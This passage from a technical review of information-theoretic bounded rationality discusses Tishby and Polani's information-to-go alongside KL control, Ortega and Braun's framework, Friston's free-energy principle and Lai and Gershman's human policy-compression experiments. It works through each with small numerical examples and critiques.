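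Tishby and Polani had described the benefit differently, writing that these policies have the tightest bound on how much total reward varies between runs. This does not imply that softer policies vary less when the rewards are known. In the three-cell corridor, the sharpest policy always takes one step, while the number of steps under the policy for β = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.53. The claim about uncertain rewards is more plausible.

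### A proof for a related method

In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) proved convergence for a method that also uses a fixed reference policy. Unlike the earlier versions, this method discounts future rewards and information costs by a factor γ below 1 per step, and it lets the agent be uncertain about the transition probabilities. The agent starts with beliefs about these probabilities and can lean towards optimistic or pessimistic alternatives, with a penalty that is again a KL divergence.

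Their first theorem shows that the free-energy equation has exactly one solution. The second shows how fast the iteration reaches it. Each round multiplies the largest possible error in any state by γ, because errors in the estimates for future states enter the new estimate only after discounting. If no reward is larger than η in absolute size, and the iteration starts from zero, the error after i rounds is at most

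γⁱ η/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, as in their experiments, 66 rounds are enough to bring the error below 0.01.

The experiments also show how soft policies affect the choice of route. Grau-Moya and colleagues placed an agent in a grid world where stepping into a hole carried a penalty of 1 and sent it back to the start. Under a tight information limit, the agent took broad corridors because its random moves made narrow ones dangerous. With a looser limit, it took the shortest route through the narrow corridors. The optimal policy thus allows for the mistakes that a limited agent will make later.

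Grau-Moya and colleagues pointed out that Tishby and Polani's reference distributions are averages taken from the process, while their own are fixed. Their proof therefore does not cover the original equations, which also have no discount factor. A proof for those equations would need to show that updating the prior cannot make the iteration cycle or reach different solutions from different starting points.

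### Perfectly adapted environments

So far the environment has been given and the agent has adapted to it. Tishby and Polani also asked which environment would suit the agent best. They held the rewards fixed and looked for the transition probabilities that minimise the first part of the free energy, the environment term minus β times the immediate reward. The answer is another exponential rule:

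q(s'|s,a) = p̂(s') exp(β R(s,a,s')) / Z(s,a)

Here Z(s,a) makes the probabilities add up to one. Tishby and Polani called an environment with these transition probabilities perfectly adapted. They argued that in such an environment all information about the future is valuable, and an agent that maximises this information also maximises its reward.

Tishby and Polani compared this to John Kelly's 1956 result on gambling. Suppose a gambler bets repeatedly on a fair coin at even odds, and a tipster predicts each flip correctly three times in four. The gambler's wealth grows fastest in the long run if she puts three quarters of it on the predicted side and one quarter on the other. It then grows by an average of 0.19 doublings per bet, which equals the number of bits each tip conveys. A more accurate tip increases the growth rate by as much as it increases the information. Most tasks do not have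 this property, because an agent can learn a great deal about its future that doesn't affect what it should do.

Tishby and Polani suggested that if gathering information uses an organism's resources, evolution should favour sensors that pick up only what is useful. Over long periods, they added, selection might even align an organism's rewards with its sources of information, as in a perfectly adapted environment. They left the question of how far real environments fit this description to future research.

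However, the formula gives a strange result for Tishby and Polani's maze. Every step there has the same reward of −1, so the exponential factor is the same for every next state and cancels out. This leaves q(s'|s,a) = p̂(s'), the uniform distribution, so the "perfectly adapted" maze would move the agent to a random cell at every step, whatever action it chose.

The reason is that the formula minimises only the immediate term and leaves out how far each next state is from the goal. In the three-cell corridor, random relocation takes 3 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 2 for a random walk. Random relocation also doesn't give the lowest free energy. At β = 1, with both information terms counted until arrival, the free energy is 3 under random relocation and 2.73 in the ordinary corridor. If the minimisation also included the terms for later steps, the agent would reach the goal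 with a probability of 0.75 at each step, and the free energy would be 1.82. The action would still make no difference, because neither the reward nor the state prior depends on it.

Kelly's gambler does not face this problem, because each bet pays out at once and does not affect later coin flips. In a task with delayed consequences, a definition of a perfectly adapted environment would have to include the free energy of the states each transition leads to.

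## Other theories of bounded decision-making, and the evidence

Several other theories of decision-making also subtract a KL divergence from expected reward, and in simple cases some of their equations are identical to Tishby and Polani's. Depending on the theory, the divergence may represent the effort of steering a system, the work of deliberation, or an error in a belief. The theories also measure the divergence against different priors.

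### KL control

In KL control, the agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state instead of choosing actions. It incurs a penalty for any departure from the passive dynamics, the probabilities with which the system would move if left alone. For example, the pilot of a boat incurs no penalty for drifting with the current but a large one for steering against it. Emanuel Todorov introduced this approach for MDPs in 2006, and Hilbert Kappen developed a related method for continuous motion.

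The charge makes the problem much easier to solve. Write p₀(s'|s) for the passive dynamics and V(s) for the best total of reward minus control cost, where the control cost is the KL divergence divided by β. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive a recursion that takes this form:

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σₛ' p₀(s'|s) exp(β [R(s') + V(s')])

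Substituting z(s) = exp(β V(s)) gives

z(s) = Σₛ' p₀(s'|s) exp(β R(s')) z(s')

Each unknown z now appears only to the first power, so a computer can find all of them with linear algebra. The ordinary Bellman equation for the best policy contains a maximum over actions, so it can't be solved this way.

The corridor of three cells had an exact solution for the same reason. Moves there never fail, so choosing an action means choosing the next cell, and an even prior over actions gives a random walk. KL control therefore gives the same policy as Tishby and Polani's theory when only the information in decisions is counted.

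KL control and Tishby and Polani's theory differ when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Suppose a reward depends on the flip of a fair coin. In KL control, the agent can raise the probability of heads to 3/4 for a penalty of 0.19 bits. Tishby and Polani's agent can only choose whether to bet, because their theory keeps the fixed transition probabilities of the ordinary decision problem. It treats information as a resource that the agent uses up in solving that problem.

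Tishby and Polani come closest to KL control in their formula for a perfectly adapted environment. In both, the transition probabilities are chosen, but Tishby and Polani's formula lacks the factor z(s'), which accounts for later steps in KL control.

Tiomkin and Tishby grouped the 2011 chapter with KL control and objected that such penalties do not directly address the rate of information flow. The objection fits methods with a fixed reference better than it fits the chapter, because the chapter's averaged prior makes the decision term a mutual information.

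### Information-theoretic bounded rationality

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun used physics to develop a theory of bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for decision-making with limited time, knowledge and computing power. Using a piston to confine a single gas molecule to a fraction p of its box, at constant temperature, takes work proportional to −log p, so each halving of the space takes the same amount. Ortega and Braun proposed that every change in a decision-maker's state takes work according to the same formula, with a conversion rate that depends on the device.

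Their derivation needs no gas. They imposed three conditions on the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities:

1. The cost depends only on the probability p of the smaller set, given the larger one.
2. The costs of successive steps add up.
3. Reaching a less probable set costs more.

Only −(1/β) log p satisfies all three, because probabilities multiply over successive steps and the logarithm turns products into sums. An agent that starts with the prior p₀ over its options and ends with the distribution p should then maximise

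Σₓ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σₓ p(x) ln [p(x)/p₀(x)]

and the solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(β U(x)) / Z

Multiplying the first expression by −β gives an information term minus β times utility, which is Tishby and Polani's free energy for one decision, but the priors differ. Ortega and Braun's p₀ is what the agent was inclined to do before it deliberated, so they penalize the agent for changing its mind. Tishby and Polani use the policy averaged over states, so they penalize it for letting its action depend on the state. If an agent begins undecided between left and right and then learns that right is always best, the penalty is 1 bit for Ortega and Braun and zero for Tishby and Polani.

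Tishby later joined this line of work as the last author of *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015), which justified the KL cost as a measure of search effort. Suppose an agent draws options at random from its prior and accepts option x with probability exp(β [U(x) − U*]), where U* is the highest utility available. The first option it accepts then has exactly the exponential distribution above. If a fraction p of the options are acceptable, the search takes 1/p draws on average, and the information cost is proportional to log(1/p).

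Ortega and colleagues simulated such a search over a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. By their formula, an agent with β = 10 inspects about 19 options on average and obtains a utility of 0.89, compared with 0.33 for picking at random. It would need no more inspections for a billion options with the same spread of utilities, whereas an agent that insists on the best option has to inspect them all.

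For sequences of decisions, they allow each step its own β. At steps where chance decides, a β near zero means that the agent trusts its model of the environment, and a negative β means that it expects worse than the model predicts. They used this to explain why most people prefer betting on a box with a known mixture of black and white balls to betting on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. The planner of Grau-Moya and colleagues, with its optimistic and pessimistic beliefs, takes the same approach. When the agent trusts its model, the environment's moves add nothing to the cost, so nothing corresponds to Tishby and Polani's environment term.

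The two schemes coincide again if the agent can also adjust its prior. The best prior is then the average of its policy over all situations, and the penalty becomes the mutual information between situation and action. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, point out that the agent can then no longer work out its response to each observation separately, because the best prior depends on how often every observation occurs. Tim Genewein, Braun and others developed this case in 2015 for systems that link perception to action and for hierarchies of decision-makers. Each member of a hierarchy has limited capacity, but the whole can process more than any one member, and different levels of abstraction arise at different positions.

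### Friston's free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses the term "free energy" for something else. According to his free-energy principle, living things keep quantities such as blood sugar within a favourable range by minimising variational free energy, a measure of error that statisticians use in approximate inference. For an observation x, possible hidden causes z, a model p₀ and a belief q about the causes, it is

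F = Σ_z q(z) log₂ [q(z)/p₀(x,z)]

If the witness who reports a fair coin flip correctly three times in four says "heads", the model gives a joint probability of 3/8 to this report and heads, and 1/8 to this report and tails. A listener who ignores the report and keeps an even belief has a free energy of 1.21 bits. The correct belief, three to one for heads, reduces free energy to its minimum of 1 bit, which is the improbability of the report itself, −log₂(1/2). The excess of 0.21 bits is the KL divergence of the listener's belief from the correct one. Minimising F therefore leads to the correct belief without the need to compute it directly, which helps when there are too many possible causes to sum over.

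Replacing p₀(x,z) with p₀(a) exp(β U(a)) turns this expression into the free energy of a bounded decision, but Gottwald and Braun argue that the two remain distinct. In Tishby and Polani's theory, moving away from the prior uses up a resource, and β sets how much reward a bit must bring in to justify its use. A bounded agent stops short of the best policy because going further would use more information than the added reward justifies. In approximate inference, reaching the correct belief uses up no resource, so β has no resource constraint to represent, and any remaining distance from that belief is simply error.

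The difference affects behaviour once inference has to produce actions. Active inference, Friston's theory of action, represents an agent's goals as a desired distribution over its future observations. Suppose an animal's desired distribution is 0.8 warm and 0.2 cold. One burrow is always warm, and another is warm on 80% of days. In the early version of active inference, the agent minimises the KL divergence between the predicted and desired distributions, so it chooses the second burrow, where the divergence is zero, over the first, where it is 0.32 bits. An agent that maximises expected utility, with the logarithm of the desired probability as its utility, chooses the burrow that is always warm.

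Gottwald and Braun found a further difficulty in the most popular version of active inference. The agent fits its beliefs to a function that depends on those same beliefs, so perception and action minimise two different quantities. A more recent version avoids this by multiplying the model by the desired probabilities. However, it is a special case of control as inference, an older method in which the agent assumes that it will succeed and infers which actions would have led to that success. None of these versions includes a penalty for information processing itself, so evidence that brains minimise variational free energy would not support information-to-go.

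### Cause, effect and memory

In a feedback loop, information flows both ways. Suppose an agent ignores its surroundings and chooses each action by flipping a coin, and the next state simply records the last action. The state and action sequences then share 1 bit per step, although the agent has taken in nothing. Ordinary mutual information therefore can't distinguish this agent from one that observes carefully, but directed information from states to actions can, because it is zero here.

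Tishby and Polani's decision term follows the order of cause and effect, since it depends only on the current state and action, but information-to-go adds it to the environment term in a single total. Tiomkin and Tishby replaced that total with separate quantities for the information flowing from states to actions and from actions to states, each with its own Bellman-type recursion. An agent with a known goal should keep the flow from states to actions as small as its reward allows. An agent that doesn't yet know its goal should make the flow from actions to states as large as possible, so that it can reach many places. Their example of the second case is choosing where to put a firehouse. On an open city grid, the block from which actions had the most influence on future states was also the block with the shortest average distance to all the others.

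For the first case, Tiomkin and Tishby used a maze of 625 cells. At β = 0.05 the agent took a route through a narrow door, and its need for information peaked at the entrance. At β = 0.005 it took a longer route around it. They concluded that a designer should choose a processor that can handle the peak as well as the average.

The cost compares the agent's next action with a prediction from its last state and action. The solution behind this simulation makes that prediction uniform over all actions, which does not follow from the definition. If the agent's last move was certain to take it into a cell where it goes right nine times in ten, the best prediction for "right" is 0.9, however many other actions there are. With a uniform prediction, the cost becomes the divergence from random behaviour, as in the version with a fixed default policy, instead of directed information. This may partly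 explain the peak at the door. If moves in the maze never failed, the true directed information would be zero everywhere, as in the five-cell corridor.

Tishby and Polani's account still leaves out the cost of memory. Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, asks what a system needs to retain about its evidence in order to act. Suppose a system is 90% confident in each of two equally common cases. Checking before acting is worth 0.35 in both. Acting without checking is worth 0.50 in the first case, where the source is reliable, and −0.10 in the second, where the source is doubtful. A system that retains only its confidence can't distinguish the cases, so it does best to check every time, and it loses 0.075 on average compared with a system that also retains one bit recording whether the source is reliable.

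Walsh minimises the mutual information between evidence and action, subject to a limit on regret, the utility lost by not choosing the best action. The best achievable utility does not depend on the choice, so this is the relevant-information problem with evidence in place of the state. Walsh places the paper in the same family as Tishby and Polani's chapter and presents it as a new interpretation of standard mathematics. The paper covers one decision at a time, and leaves open the problem of longer runs, in which a detail that does not affect the present action can still be worth remembering for a later one.

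### Policy compression in people

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) tested whether people limit the information they use in the way these theories predict. They recruited 200 people online for three learning tasks, each with a control condition and an altered one. Participants saw one of three images at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys was most likely to earn a point. Lai and Gershman measured policy complexity, the mutual information between image and key, which is the decision cost in relevant information.

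Their model predicts that people with limited capacity will favour keys that they press often, even for images where those keys are no better than the alternatives. The two rival models, standard reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning combined with working memory, do not predict this. The table gives the changes from the control condition, with effect sizes in standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives the bias towards the frequent key for each image where the model predicted one.

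| Altered condition | Policy complexity | Average reward | Bias towards the frequent key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image appears on 60% of trials | no clear change | higher (0.34) | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| One key is correct for all three images, and two images also have a second correct key | lower (0.20) | higher (0.89) | 0.31 and 0.34 |
| Time limit of 1 second instead of 2 | lower (0.50) | lower (0.49) | 0.32 |

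The second task shows the preference for simple policies most clearly. Always pressing the shared key earns every point and requires no information about the image. When two keys were equally good, participants tended to choose the shared one.

In the first task, each image had its own best key, so a prior that weights the three images equally, as Tishby and Polani's does, would not favour any key. Explaining the bias that Lai and Gershman found requires a prior that weights images by how often they appear, a correction proposed by van Dijk and Polani and later by Archer and colleagues. But the effect is small, and a habit of pressing the same key might contribute to it.

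People with more complex policies also took longer to respond (correlations of 0.51 to 0.67 across the tasks and conditions). Both rival models predicted the opposite. The complexity of a participant's policy in one task correlated moderately with its complexity in the others (0.43 to 0.57), which could reflect either a stable limit on capacity or a stable willingness to make an effort. In older data from 40 people, the bias was present however many images they had to learn, but it grew only slightly, and perhaps not steadily, as the number increased.

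The compression model's fit was far from perfect, because most participants earned less than the best possible reward for the information they used. The statistical scores also did not show which version of the model was right.

The study tests a single-decision cost, not information-to-go. Pressing a key had no effect on which image came next, so no choice could make later decisions easier or harder. A test of information-to-go would need a task like van Dijk and Polani's crossing, where routes with equal rewards require different amounts of attention later on.

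### Do bits measure computing effort?

Mutual information measures how strongly an agent's action depends on the state, regardless of how much computation it takes to choose the action. For example, one task might be to say whether a 300-digit number is even, and another to say whether an odd 300-digit number is prime. If both answers are equally likely in each task, a perfect policy requires 1 bit in both, but checking whether a number is even only takes a glance at the last digit, while testing whether it is prime takes a great deal of arithmetic.

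The search model of Ortega and colleagues offers a partial reply, since it ties the KL penalty to a number of operations. In the earlier choice between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the policy for β = 1 needs 0.16 bits. Random search with the acceptance rule produces this policy in 1.46 draws on average, and the base-2 logarithm of 1.46 is 0.55. The KL penalty is never more than the logarithm of the expected number of draws, and the two are equal when the agent accepts only the best options. But every extra bit doubles the search. The penalty rises as much from 20 bits to 21 as from 0 to 1, even though the later increase adds about a million draws and the earlier one adds a single draw.

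Lai and Gershman suppose that the brain stores actions in a code, with shorter codewords for more frequent actions, and reads it at a constant rate. Response time would then grow in proportion to the number of bits, whereas under random search it would grow exponentially. With only three keys, a policy needs at most 1.58 bits, and over such a narrow range, a positive correlation between bits and response time is not enough alone to decide between the two accounts.

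Gottwald and Braun defend a more modest claim, that a KL cost can stand in for one resource, such as time, when the others stay fixed. The cost depends only on where deliberation starts and ends, not on the process in between, and it does not determine how to weigh time against memory or energy. They compare it to Shannon's limits on communication, which set the best performance any code can achieve but do not specify how to build such a code.

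Another objection is that finding the best trade-off between reward and information is often harder than the original problem. Counting the computation this takes as part of the trade-off creates a further problem, and so on without end. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent searches until its resources run out, without ever solving the trade-off, and that only an outside observer sees a balance between utility and resource use.

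This reply does not apply to Tishby and Polani's iteration, which repeatedly evaluates every state and action and also updates a prior, so each round takes more work than a round of ordinary value iteration. Information-to-go is therefore better understood as a measure of what is needed to carry out a policy than to find one. Lai and Gershman similarly distinguish among the bits needed to encode a policy, the data needed to learn it and the operations needed to run an algorithm. Ortega and colleagues, including Tishby, wrote in 2015 that the exact relationship between information costs and the time and memory a computation uses was not known.
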